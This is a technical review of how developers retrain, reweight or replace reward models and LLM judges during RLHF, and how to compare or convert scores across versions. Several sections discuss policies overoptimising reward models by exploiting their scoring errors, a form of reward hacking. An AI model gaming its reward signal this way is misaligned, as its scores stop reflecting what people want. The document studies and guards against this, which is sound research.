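Going back to an earlier checkpoint limits the damage from a reward model's errors, but it also gives up whatever the policy could still have learned. Developers can instead repair the reward model and keep training. They can reweight the labels they already have, collect new ones on the policy's latest answers, or let the reward model update itself during the run. Each of these repairs changes how the reward model scores answers, so a reward curve that spans a repair reflects both the policy's progress and the change in scoring.

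### Why more early labels may not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model can keep failing on new kinds of answers even with unlimited labels on the early policy's answers. If too few labels were the only cause, more of them should eventually fix the problem, since even an early policy occasionally writes something unusual.

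The argument depends on two conditions. The first is covariate shift, in which the mix of answers changes while people's preferences between any two answers stay the same. The second is misspecification, which means that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Because an exact fit is impossible, training produces the parameters that fit best on the answers the early policy writes most often.

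In an invented example, answers are short, medium or long. People prefer a medium answer to either of the others 73% of the time and have no preference between short and long. The reward model cannot represent these preferences because it can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each step up in length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the early policy's answers | 49% | 49% | 2% |
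| Score after fitting to early answers | 0 | 0.79 | 1.57 |
| Share of the later policy's answers | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Score after fitting to later answers | 0 | −0.79 | −1.57 |

Nearly all the informative early pairs compare short answers with medium ones, so the best fit is a bonus of 0.79 for each step up in length. This fit predicts that people prefer long answers to medium ones 69% of the time, but the true figure is 27%. The table's figures are calculated for unlimited labels, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not change them. A policy trained on these scores writes longer answers, which are the ones the scores get wrong.

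Fitting the same simple model to the later policy's answers turns the bonus for length into a penalty. The reward model now correctly ranks medium answers above long ones, but it also wrongly ranks short answers above medium ones. The original version scores the later policy 0.74 points higher on average than the earlier policy, while the retrained version scores it 0.74 points lower. The policies are equally good, since 49% of the answers from each are medium. Retraining fixed the reward signal for the next stretch of training but did not produce a valid comparison of the two policies.

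Real reward models have billions of parameters and can represent functions far more complex than a straight line. Human preferences are almost certainly more complex still, but we can't infer from this how large the resulting error is. In practice, a shortage of labels on unusual answers probably matters at least as much.

### Reweighting the labels that already exist

Ackermann and colleagues' remedy needs no new labels. For every labelled pair of answers A and B, they compute an importance weight,

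weight = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_start(A) × π_start(B)]

where π_now(A) is the probability that the current policy writes A and π_start(A) is the probability that the starting policy wrote it. They multiply the pair's loss by this weight. Averaged over pairs from the starting policy, the starting probabilities cancel, and what remains is the average loss on pairs that the current policy would write.

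In the invented case, a medium–long pair gets a weight of 24.5 and a short–medium pair gets 0.04. With enough labels, the weighted fit to the old data gives the penalty of 0.79, the same as a fit to labels on the new policy's answers. But medium–long pairs make up 2% of the old pairs and have 48% of the weight, so with 1,000 labels, the sign of the result depends on about 20 of them. Ackermann and colleagues derive a theoretical bound in which the sampling error grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a weight ten times as large takes a hundred times as many labels to offset. If the old data contain no long answers, there are no medium–long pairs to reweight.

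The full procedure alternates between the two models:

1. The starting policy writes pairs of answers, a gold reward model picks the winners, and a smaller reward model learns from them.
2. The policy trains against that reward model for 100,000 sampled answers.
3. The researchers compute the weights under the current policy and retrain the reward model on the original pairs.
4. They make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset the network that estimates the baseline, and train the policy against the new reward model.

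They then repeat the last two steps. The 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs and also evaluated the results. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
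| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short chats, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chats, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, and they persisted when the language model GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge (57.0% without correction, 70.4% with two corrections). Retraining added little time, lengthening the whole run from 549 minutes to 653.

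Importance weighting probably explains only part of the improvement. Raw weights on whole answers vary wildly, so the researchers capped them and then raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that the current policy is a million times less likely to write than the starting policy still has a weight of 0.986, and no pair can have a weight above 1.0023, so the method is close to retraining without weights.

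Their ablation also supports this. In a single run on summaries, ordinary training reached 59.6% and training with two corrections reached 71.7%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights, or from having a new reward model whose particular errors the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit. Retraining with equal weights would separate these explanations, but the ablations don't include it. The clearest demonstration of the weighting is a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model, where the researchers used raw weights. The policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary training improved at first and then got worse.

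### Fresh labels, and a falling accuracy figure

Collecting new labels on the current policy's answers avoids the instability of extreme weights. Bai and colleagues retrained roughly weekly, each time having crowdworkers compare answers from their best current policies and adding the results to the reward model's training data. They wanted more data at high scores, where their earlier reward models had been least reliable.

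Their final reward model picked the answer people preferred in 74%, 70% and 67% of held-out pairs from three successively better groups of systems. The decline may mean that the reward model became less reliable as the systems improved, but a reward model that was working perfectly could produce the same figures.

If all the pairs in a group are equally hard, a perfectly calibrated reward model is right 74% of the time when the score gap is 1.05 and 67% when it is 0.71. A one-third drop in the typical quality difference between two answers would therefore explain the entire fall in accuracy, and the difference may well shrink that much when both answers come from strong systems.

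A second set of labels on the same pairs could help separate the explanations. Under the same simplifying assumption, if harder pairs are the whole explanation, two labellers should agree on about 62% of the pairs from the weakest systems and 56% of those from the strongest. If they agreed on 62% of the pairs in both groups, people would be seeing differences in the newest answers that the reward model had missed.

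The three figures also can't show whether the weekly retraining worked, because they don't include the previous reward model's accuracy on the newest pairs. If that had been 61%, compared with 67% for the retrained model, retraining would have raised accuracy by 6 points, even though the retrained model was still less accurate on new answers than on old ones.

### Which choices matter over several rounds

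Developers who retrain a reward model over several rounds have to decide whether to keep the old labels, whether to keep using the old reward models, and where the policy should start each time. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared these options over four rounds. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between the answers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. The team ran nearly every set-up with eight random seeds.

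| Choice | Options compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all labels from all rounds | All labels did best |
| Reward | Newest reward model; mean score of all versions; lowest score of all versions; one model with averaged parameters | Combining small reward models brought no clear gain over using the newest |
| Policy at the start of a round | The original fine-tuned model; a point between the last round's first and final policies; the last round's final policy | The original model was most robust |

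The benefit of retraining was clearest far from the starting policy. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the gold scores of first-round policies fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores there, whichever labels the reward model was trained on. Using all the labels helped most at divergences between 50 and 200. Improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained in every set-up.

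Keeping all the labels may help mostly because it provides more data. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all of them had four times as much data as the others. The fixed-size sample, which mixed old and new labels without increasing the total, did only slightly better than the latest labels alone. Still, keeping the old labels takes no extra work. A policy that restarts from the original model also goes back to writing the kinds of answers seen in early rounds, so the reward model still has to score those correctly.

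Policies that continued from the previous round's final state failed to recover. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their mean gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model kept getting new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. This is plausible, because a better reward model has little to reinforce if the policy has almost stopped writing good answers. Starting from a point between the last round's first and final policies worked better on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most still did not recover.

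With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores of all versions, or taking the lowest, came close to the results from using all the labels. All these models are very small by current standards, so the ranking of options is less certain to apply to larger models than the warning about continuing from a damaged policy.

Wolf and colleagues also tracked how far each proxy was from the gold model by standardising both sets of scores and computing the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy rose again at high KL divergence in every round, which suggests that some mismatch survived retraining. But this measure compares the distributions of scores, not the scores each answer received. If a proxy ranked every answer in reverse and the scores were symmetrically distributed, the discrepancy would still be zero,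 so a low value is weak evidence that two scorers agree.

### Reward models that change during the run

Two methods from 2026 update the reward much more often and without new human labels. They get the information for the update from different sources.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, a method in which the reward model learns from its own scores. SAVE adds a second output to the reward model that estimates the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. At each step, the policy writes a group of answers, and SAVE labels those that score above the estimated average as good and those below it as bad. It leaves out answers close to the average, using a stricter cutoff at first than later. It then updates the reward model to push the good answers' scores further above the average and the bad answers' scores further below it, and trains the policy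 on the updated scores.

SAVE's update reinforces the reward model's existing scoring, including its errors. If the model overrates a flawed answer, SAVE labels that answer good and raises its score again. The method can make a reward model more decisive and consistent, but it has no outside evidence to correct mistakes the model makes consistently.

The measured gains are small. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3% with one policy and 76.7% with another, while ordinary further training on existing preference data reached 76.4%. On the benchmark PPE Preference, which is built from people's votes, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 68.6% with the first policy but fell to 67.5% with the second. A seemingly minor change, replacing the learned estimate with the group's actual mean score, cut the average to about 69%, so this kind of self-training can also make the reward model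 much less accurate.

SAVE also affects what the reward model's scores mean. Its labels contain none of the human disagreement that gives scores their unit, and the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, so the scale may well stretch during training. The reward model also changes at every step, so no two points on the training curve come from the same version of the model.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate AI agent to review the reward system during training. The reward comes from a judge model that follows a set of criteria and scoring rules. Every five training steps, the agent examines the policy's recent answers and their scores. If it finds a fault in the scoring, it proposes several revisions to the system. *EvoRS* scores the same answers with the current system and each revision, then adopts the revision that best fixes the fault without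 disturbing scores that were already sound. If no revision helps, it keeps the current system.

One reason to retrain the reward model is that a fixed scorer can become less able to tell the policy's answers apart. In one run, Li and colleagues used an unchanged checklist to score answers from before training and from step 120. The mean score rose from 0.88 to 0.95, and the share of prompts on which every answer got the same score rose from 19% to 53%. The policy had nothing to learn from on those prompts. But this doesn't happen with every fixed scorer. When the judge scored answers on a continuous scale, the spread of scores within a prompt grew over the same period.

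Revising the reward helped much more on role-play than on writing. On a role-play benchmark, the policy started at 60.9, fell to 59.9 with a fixed rubric and rose to 65.7 with EvoRS. On a writing benchmark, it rose from 54.9 to 56.3 with the fixed rubric and to 57.0 with EvoRS. Three other language models judged both benchmarks, so these scores don't depend on the changing reward.

### Training a judge on the policy's own answers

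Instead of constantly updating the judge, researchers can fit it to the policy it will score before training starts. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter policy write answers to hard mathematics problems. A larger model marked the answers correct or incorrect, and a 32-billion-parameter judge learned to predict those marks. The researchers then trained the policy against the judge, without giving the judge the correct answers.

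With a specially trained 32-billion-parameter model as the judge, the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. The score reached 41.9% when the same model was prompted to judge without the special training, and 41.3% with a prompted 120-billion-parameter model. With the best conventional reward model, it reached only 36.1%.

The trained judge beat the prompted judge by 1.5 points, but it also had nearly 19,000 extra marked examples, so the lead doesn't show how much using the policy's own answers helped. A fairer test compares it with a judge trained on another model's answers. Aggarwal and colleagues report that judges trained on the policy's own answers also did better in that comparison, and that judges trained on other models' answers had trouble giving accurate signals.

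The judge's training data was fully on-policy only at the start. The judge learned from answers the policy gave before policy training began, then stayed fixed for up to 1,000 steps, so its data matched the policy less and less. The policy still improved by 8 points, which suggests that a fixed judge can stay useful for a while when it is much stronger than the policy and the answers are objectively right or wrong.

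### Rewards that work only for the policy they grew up with

A reward model trained alongside one policy may work only for that policy. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this in small grid-like problems and simulated control tasks. They trained a reward model alongside a policy, then used the finished reward model to train a new policy from scratch. In some cases the new policy failed, even though the original had done well. How badly it failed depended on the reward model's design and the mix of behaviour in its training data.

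The invented example with three answer lengths shows one way this can happen. The refitted reward model penalizes length, which is right for a policy choosing between medium and long answers. A new policy that starts out writing short and medium answers would learn from the same scores to write short ones, and its quality would fall to zero. The later data contained too few short answers for the reward model to learn that they are poor.

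The evidence from language models is mixed. When Li and colleagues trained a new policy from the first step with the final version of their evolved reward, the policy scored 60.6 on the role-play benchmark, slightly below its starting score and 5 points below the policy trained with the changing reward. In SAVE, by contrast, a new policy trained against the finished reward model did slightly better than the policy that had trained alongside it, with a length-controlled win rate of 54.2% compared with 53.3% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

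SAVE's reward model began with extensive preference data from many sources, which may have kept it reliable on the kinds of answers the policy gave early on. That would also fit McKinney and colleagues' finding about the mix of training data, and it's another reason to keep old labels. High scores for the policy that was trained alongside a reward model are poor evidence that the reward model captures what people want. Training a second policy from the original starting point is a much harder test of the reward model.

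### The case for freezing and the case for updating

Freezing the scorer gives developers one continuous curve, in which any change must come from the answers, and anyone can rescore an old checkpoint and get the same number. Updating the scorer removes these advantages. After each update, the average score can jump because the origin or scale changed, and it can even fall while the policy improves. If the updates use the scorer's own judgements, as in SAVE, the developer can't rule out that part of a rise comes from the scorer giving higher scores to the policy's habits.

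One argument for updating the reward model is that a frozen one can produce a continuous curve that is wrong throughout. In the three-lengths example, the frozen model's scores rise smoothly and reproducibly by 0.74 points for a policy that hasn't improved at all. A frozen scorer can also stop distinguishing good answers from better ones, as the checklist did, and then its curve goes flat although people may still see progress. When the policy trains against a frozen scorer, every extra step gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the scorer's errors. Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed reward system can't remain reliable on open-ended tasks, however thorough it is.

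That conclusion goes further than their evidence, since fixed rubrics did improve writing in their own experiments, and Aggarwal and colleagues got good results from a fixed judge. But for long runs on tasks without clear right answers, the evidence favours updating the reward that the policy trains on, though not using that reward to measure progress. Ackermann and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues changed the training scorer repeatedly but measured every result with a fixed gold model. Li and colleagues relied on external benchmarks and judges to measure progress.

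The two sides mostly disagree because they have different uses for a reward model in mind. A model used for training has to rank the answers the policy is writing now, while a model used to compare two checkpoints has to score both checkpoints' answers by the same standard. One model can rarely do both over a long run, but using a second one for measurement takes little extra compute, because it only needs to score a sample of answers from each saved checkpoint.

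### A schedule with two scorers

A workable schedule might run as follows:

1. Before training, set aside one reward model for measurement and fix the prompts on which it will score every checkpoint. Keep it out of training altogether.
2. Train the policy against a second reward model. Save checkpoints along with their answers to the fixed prompts, and record both models' scores.
3. At the end of each round, have people compare answers from the newest checkpoint with answers from the previous one. Use part of these labels to test both reward models and keep that part out of training.
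4. Retrain the second reward model on the remaining new labels plus all the old ones. Before switching to it, score the saved answers with the outgoing and the incoming version.
5. Start the next round from the original fine-tuned model, or at least from a checkpoint that shows no sign of overoptimisation, and mark the change of reward model on every plot.

A frozen copy of the first training reward model would overstate the first round's progress, so a separate reward model should be used to measure it, like the test reward model that Bai and colleagues trained on a separate half of the data.

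The table gives invented results from three rounds. The predicted win rates come from the frozen scores, on the assumption that the score gap is the same on every prompt.

| Checkpoint | Score from that round's training reward model | Frozen score | Predicted win rate over the previous checkpoint | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.0 | | |
| End of round 1 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 67% | 66% |
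| End of round 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 62% | 61% |
| End of round 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 60% | 49% |

The training score fell from 2.4 to 1.1 in the second round, but a different reward model produced the second number, so we can't infer anything about the policy from the fall. The frozen score rose, and people agreed that the answers had improved. In the third round both scores rose, but people saw no improvement. With 400 comparisons, chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point shortfall. The frozen scorer is no longer a good guide to this policy's answers, and the developer should choose a replacement.

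Deciding in advance what counts as failure, such as a gap of more than 10 points between predicted and observed win rates, removes the temptation to keep a reward model because its scores look good. The replacement model should score every answer saved since the start of the project, and the team should publish the new score curve beside the old one. This requires the team to have kept the answers as well as the scores.

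## Carrying scores over from one reward model version to the next

When developers replace a reward model, the old version's scores stay in use in progress charts, published results and the cut-offs that filter out bad answers. It is best to rescore the old answers with the new version, but developers who kept only the scores, or can't afford to rescore everything, need to know whether they can translate one version's scores into the other's. An anchor set, a fixed set of prompts and answers that both versions score, helps them find out.

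### Checking a new version before using it

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, propose a series of checks for teams that replace one judge with another. With small changes, it also works for reward models:

1. Freeze the anchor set before looking at any of the new version's scores. Include answers that people have labelled as clearly good and clearly flawed, as well as ordinary ones, and keep the whole set out of every version's training data.
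2. Score the anchors with both versions.
3. Score them a second time with each version to measure repeat noise. A judge that writes its grade as text may give the same answer a different grade on the second run.
4. Go through the checks in the table from top to bottom, and stop at the first problem.

| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution loss | Good and flawed answers get nearly the same score | Withhold the new version |
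| Order change | The two versions disagree with each other more than either disagrees with itself | Rescore the old answers, or keep the old version |
| Origin or scale change | The order holds, but the mean or spread differs | Convert the scores |

The order of the checks matters because each one relies on the one before it. If a new version gives almost every answer the same score, its ranking is mostly ties, and comparing it with the old ranking is pointless. If the ranking has changed, a conversion can make the two averages match but leave many individual scores wrong.

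Zhang and Yang also suggest withholding a judge if more than half of its scores fall on one value, or if good and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations. They would convert scores if the versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions. They chose these limits after seeing most of their data, so other teams should treat them as starting points.

### A linear conversion

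If only the origin and scale have changed, two means and two standard deviations are enough for a conversion:

converted score = old mean + (new score − new mean) × (old standard deviation / new standard deviation)

Suppose the anchors have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0 under the old version, and a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 2.0 under the new one. A new score of 3.4 then becomes

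0.2 + (3.4 − 1.4) × (1.0 / 2.0) = 1.2

Both scores are one standard deviation above the anchors' mean. The same formula works in reverse for cut-offs. A filter that kept answers scoring above 1.2 under the old version should use 3.4 under the new one. If the developers left the cut-off at 1.2 and the anchors' scores follow a normal distribution, the filter would keep 54% of the anchors instead of 16%.

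The conversion turns a gap of 2 between new scores into a gap of 1, which lowers the predicted win rate from 88% to 73%. It doesn't show which scale predicts human choices better.

### Equal old scores, different new ones

A function that converts old scores to new ones gives one output for each old score. If two answers had the same old score but have different new ones, no such function can reproduce both new scores.

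The meaning of a reward model's scores changes whenever a new version weighs qualities differently. For example, the old version's score might be correctness + warmth, and the new version's 3 × correctness + 0.5 × warmth + 0.3.

| | Correctness | Warmth | Old score | New score | New score converted to the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Answer B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

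An old score of 1.2 could belong to a correct, cold answer or a wrong, friendly one, so we can't tell from it whether the new score should be 3.4 or 1.4. Zhang and Yang prove a general version of this, assuming that each version's score rises with a weighted sum of an answer's qualities and that answers vary enough in those qualities. Under these assumptions, a single order-preserving conversion exists only if multiplying all the old weights by the same positive number gives the new ones. Otherwise, the two versions rank some pairs of answers in opposite orders.

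A conversion can still be useful for averages. If the old and new scores have a correlation of 0.8 across the anchors, the converted scores typically differ from the actual old scores by √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or 0.63 old standard deviations. For the mean of 200 similar answers, the typical error falls to about 0.04. A team could therefore convert a checkpoint's mean score quite accurately even if many individual scores are wrong, provided the checkpoint's answers resemble the anchors.

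### Three judge replacements

Zhang and Yang tested how judges change between versions by having an older and a newer model from each of three open-weight language model families grade machine learning research proposals. The 348 proposals included 48 anchors, of which 12 were sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. Including follow-up experiments, the study used 14,882 judge calls. The researchers fixed their main analyses before collecting each batch of results.

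| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in mean on anchors (standard deviations) | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift in mean on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Tied pairs | 18% | 26% | 86% |
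| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

These results contradict the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Two of the three judges became clearly more lenient, and Gemma's shift towards strictness on the other proposals was small enough to be due to chance.

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different justification for each one, and when asked only to list defects, it separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor had. It failed when turning its assessment into a number. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, made no difference, but rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores. On 48 samples of computer code, the same judge's scores varied normally, with at most 31% on one value, so a team that tested it only on code would have missed the failure.

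Picking 30% of the proposals at random would change about 70% of the selection, so a change of 59% is not far from chance. Part of that change is noise between runs, because the old Mistral judge changed 38% of its own top 30% when it graded the proposals a second time. After subtracting the average change between two runs of the same version, Zhang and Yang attribute 12 percentage points of change to the Qwen replacement, 35 to the Gemma replacement and 14 to the Mistral replacement. These figures imply total changes of about 38%, 52% and 34%, but the Gemma and Mistral totals don't match the table. With 86% of pairs tied, the rule for breaking ties probably decides much of the Mistral selection, so the 93% figure is better evidence of failure than the 59%.

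Gemma's ranking of proposals changed most by the measure that allows for noise, although its mean score barely moved on the ordinary pool of proposals. A team that compared only means would have approved the new version as a near-identical replacement. The change in ranking makes the old scores impossible to convert, but adopting the new version might still have been right, because its scores matched human reviewers' ratings of soundness better than those of any other judge in the study.

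The researchers also checked whether the two versions' scores differed because the versions had different factual knowledge. Giving both versions the same factual notes about each proposal narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could have been chance. Irrelevant notes of the same length and format had at least as much effect.

### How well conversion worked

Zhang and Yang fitted a linear conversion to 24 anchors for Qwen and Gemma, and required it to remove two thirds of the mean difference on other proposals. It failed both times. For Qwen, it overshot, turning a difference of 0.18 standard deviations into one of 0.20 in the opposite direction. For Gemma, it increased the difference from 0.06 to 0.74. The old Gemma judge had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, a range too narrow to estimate how far the scale had stretched.

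Better anchors reduced the mean difference between old and new scores but could not restore individual scores. The typical conversion fitted to 80 randomly chosen proposals removed 81% of the mean difference for Qwen but only 25% for Gemma. Even a conversion fitted to all the proposals reduced the spread of the differences only from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

This failure probably has different causes in the two families. Across two grading runs, the Qwen differences on individual proposals correlated at only 0.25, which suggests that about three quarters of their variation was noise that no conversion could have predicted. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so most of the variation was real. The new Gemma judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the third of the proposals that reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the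 third they rated highest. A linear conversion would have corrected a simple stretch of the scale, but the old judge had hardly distinguished weak proposals from strong ones, so its scores didn't contain the information that a conversion would need.

Conversion did help when the order of the scores was mostly intact. Zhang and Yang also tested replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, hosted by OpenAI. The new judge was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions gave different pass/fail decisions on 33% of the proposals at a fixed threshold. An order-preserving conversion fitted to the 48 anchors cut this to 19%. Because it preserved order, it couldn't change which proposals ranked in the top 30%. The anchors also understated the problem, with a shift of only 0.45 standard deviations and different decisions in 12.5% of cases.

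### An offset measured on one dataset may not fit another

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested how version changes affect the scores given to student essays. Twelve judges graded 977 Portuguese essays for Brazil's national exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays. The judges included five pairs of older and newer models. In every pair, the two models' average scores on the Portuguese essays differed by more than chance could explain. One model became unavailable before the English essays were graded, so only four pairs can be compared across languages. The table gives the shifts as a percentage of the scale, with positive numbers where the newer model was more lenient. Each English figure is the difference between the two models' average severities over four sets of essays.

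| Replacement | Portuguese essays | English essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +4.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −13.3% | +3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −1.9% | −0.6% |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +12.5% | +10.3% |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −7.1% | −2.0% |

The newer Sonnet was much stricter on the Portuguese essays and slightly more lenient on the English ones. A team that measured the shift in Portuguese and added 13 points out of 100 to every English score would have made the English results worse. The two sets also had different grading instructions and types of essay, so language may not be the cause. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same Portuguese essays, some judges became stricter by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, and others became more lenient by up to 0.41. A conversion between two versions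 therefore applies only to the dataset and instructions it was measured on.

Anchors from the right dataset corrected the averages well. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would make a group of students whose writing hadn't changed appear to drop 133 points. Calibrating each version separately on 100 essays with human scores reduced this false drop to almost nothing on average, and to within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. Individual scores improved much less. Across all judges, the typical error relative to the human score fell from 191 points to 160 after correcting the mean and to 154 after a linear conversion. A more flexible conversion that matched the whole distribution of scores only reduced the error to 178 points, because it overfitted the small sample.

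Detecting a shift takes fewer essays than correcting one. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Companies often use judges to monitor AI products, and a judge on someone else's server can change without notice. If average scores fall, the product may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes these two causes using anchors that have human ratings. The current judge regularly rescores old anchors while it scores the product's new answers. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings changes, the judge must have changed.

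Checking this gap again and again creates a statistical problem, since a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will eventually give a false alarm if someone runs it often enough. Repeating an ordinary test on recent scores gave false alarms in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a running bet that the judge has changed. The bet starts with a stake of 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by

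1 + bet size × (difference from the original gap, in the direction of the bet)

If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. There are ten such bets, two directions for each of the five qualities being graded, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

Li tested the method on two real changes. In the first, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on general chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 answers. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 answers, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

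In the second test, a stricter prompt lowered the judge's scores enough to make the product look worse. At the best setting, the method reported a change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. The product had also got worse in half of these runs, but the method is designed to report only the judge's change when both change. After an alarm, the team still has to rescore recent and older answers with one judge to learn whether the product also declined.

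### From judges to reward models

The studies by Zhang and Yang, Sunkavalli and Li all concern judges that write their grades as text, but some of their conclusions hold for any scorer. No conversion can recover a difference that the old scores didn't record, and changing the policy can't affect the scores of frozen anchors.

The sizes of these shifts don't carry over to reward models trained on pairs. Sunkavalli's judges graded on a scale with written definitions, so a shift of 133 points shows that a new version applied those definitions differently. In a reward model trained on pairs, the origin can shift by any amount as an accident of training, and the shift is no evidence of whether the new version is stricter.

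The order check also has to account for the constant that a reward model adds for each prompt. If a new version changes these constants, it can reorder answers to different prompts without changing how it ranks answers to the same prompt. The check should therefore compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, so the anchor set needs at least two answers per prompt. For the same reason, developers should calculate the standard deviations for a conversion within prompts.

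Training a second copy of a reward model with a different random seed is a better way to measure noise than scoring the anchors twice, which reveals almost nothing because a single model gives the same answer the same score every time, apart from rounding. The copies that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained, for example, ranked 15 to 19% of pairs differently. So if a new version disagrees with the old one on 17% of pairs, its new data or design may not have changed what it rewards. Developers would still have to rescore those pairs, because their old scores are wrong by the new version's standard.

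Resolution loss would also look different in reward models, because they output continuous numbers and it is very unlikely that 93% of answers would get exactly the same score. Developers should check whether the gap between good and flawed answers has shrunk relative to the spread among answers of similar quality. A small gap alone isn't a warning sign, because dividing every score by 10 shrinks the gaps without losing any information.

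The closest evidence on trained scorers comes from Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025). In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, they trained judges on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems. Some judges were trained on answers from older, weaker language models, and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. Every judge trained on the older answers was less accurate on the newer ones, and training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points. On the older answers, judges trained on the newer ones did about as well as those trained on the older ones, and sometimes better.

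This result supports rescoring old answers with a new version, but it doesn't help with converting old scores, because these judges pick a winner without giving scores. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) compares successive reward models by how often each beats the other and by benchmark accuracy. Those figures can show which version chooses better, but not what score in one version corresponds to 1.2 in the other. Direct evidence on conversion between reward model versions is therefore scarce, and developers should test any conversion on their own anchors before relying on it.

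### Successive reward models in Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta frequently replaced its reward models while developing a chatbot. Meta collected human preferences in weekly batches, over 1.4 million comparisons in all, and used them to train better reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used these reward models to train five successive versions of the chatbot.

Meta used its latest reward models to choose among candidate chatbots at each stage, and checked major versions with human evaluations. Because the same reward models score all the candidates at a stage, their scores don't need converting. Charting progress across all five stages would still require rescoring the earlier chatbots' answers. Meta also scored answers with a more general reward model trained on public data to check whether its own reward models' scores were drifting away from human preferences, and saw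 no sign of this.

Meta had both the new chatbot and its predecessor write answers for the next round of human labelling. This let it compare the two directly on new prompts, at no extra cost and without relying on any reward model.

Meta charted its chatbot's progress by how often each version beat ChatGPT. A win rate depends only on which of two answers to a prompt scores higher, so changes in the scores' origin or scale can't affect it, but changes in how they rank the answers can. Meta warned that its reward models might favour its chatbot, and they gave it a larger lead than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 still preferred the last version more than 60% of the time. When people judged helpfulness, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, close to an even result. The human evaluation used different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that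 a win rate can overstate progress even though it doesn't depend on origin or scale.

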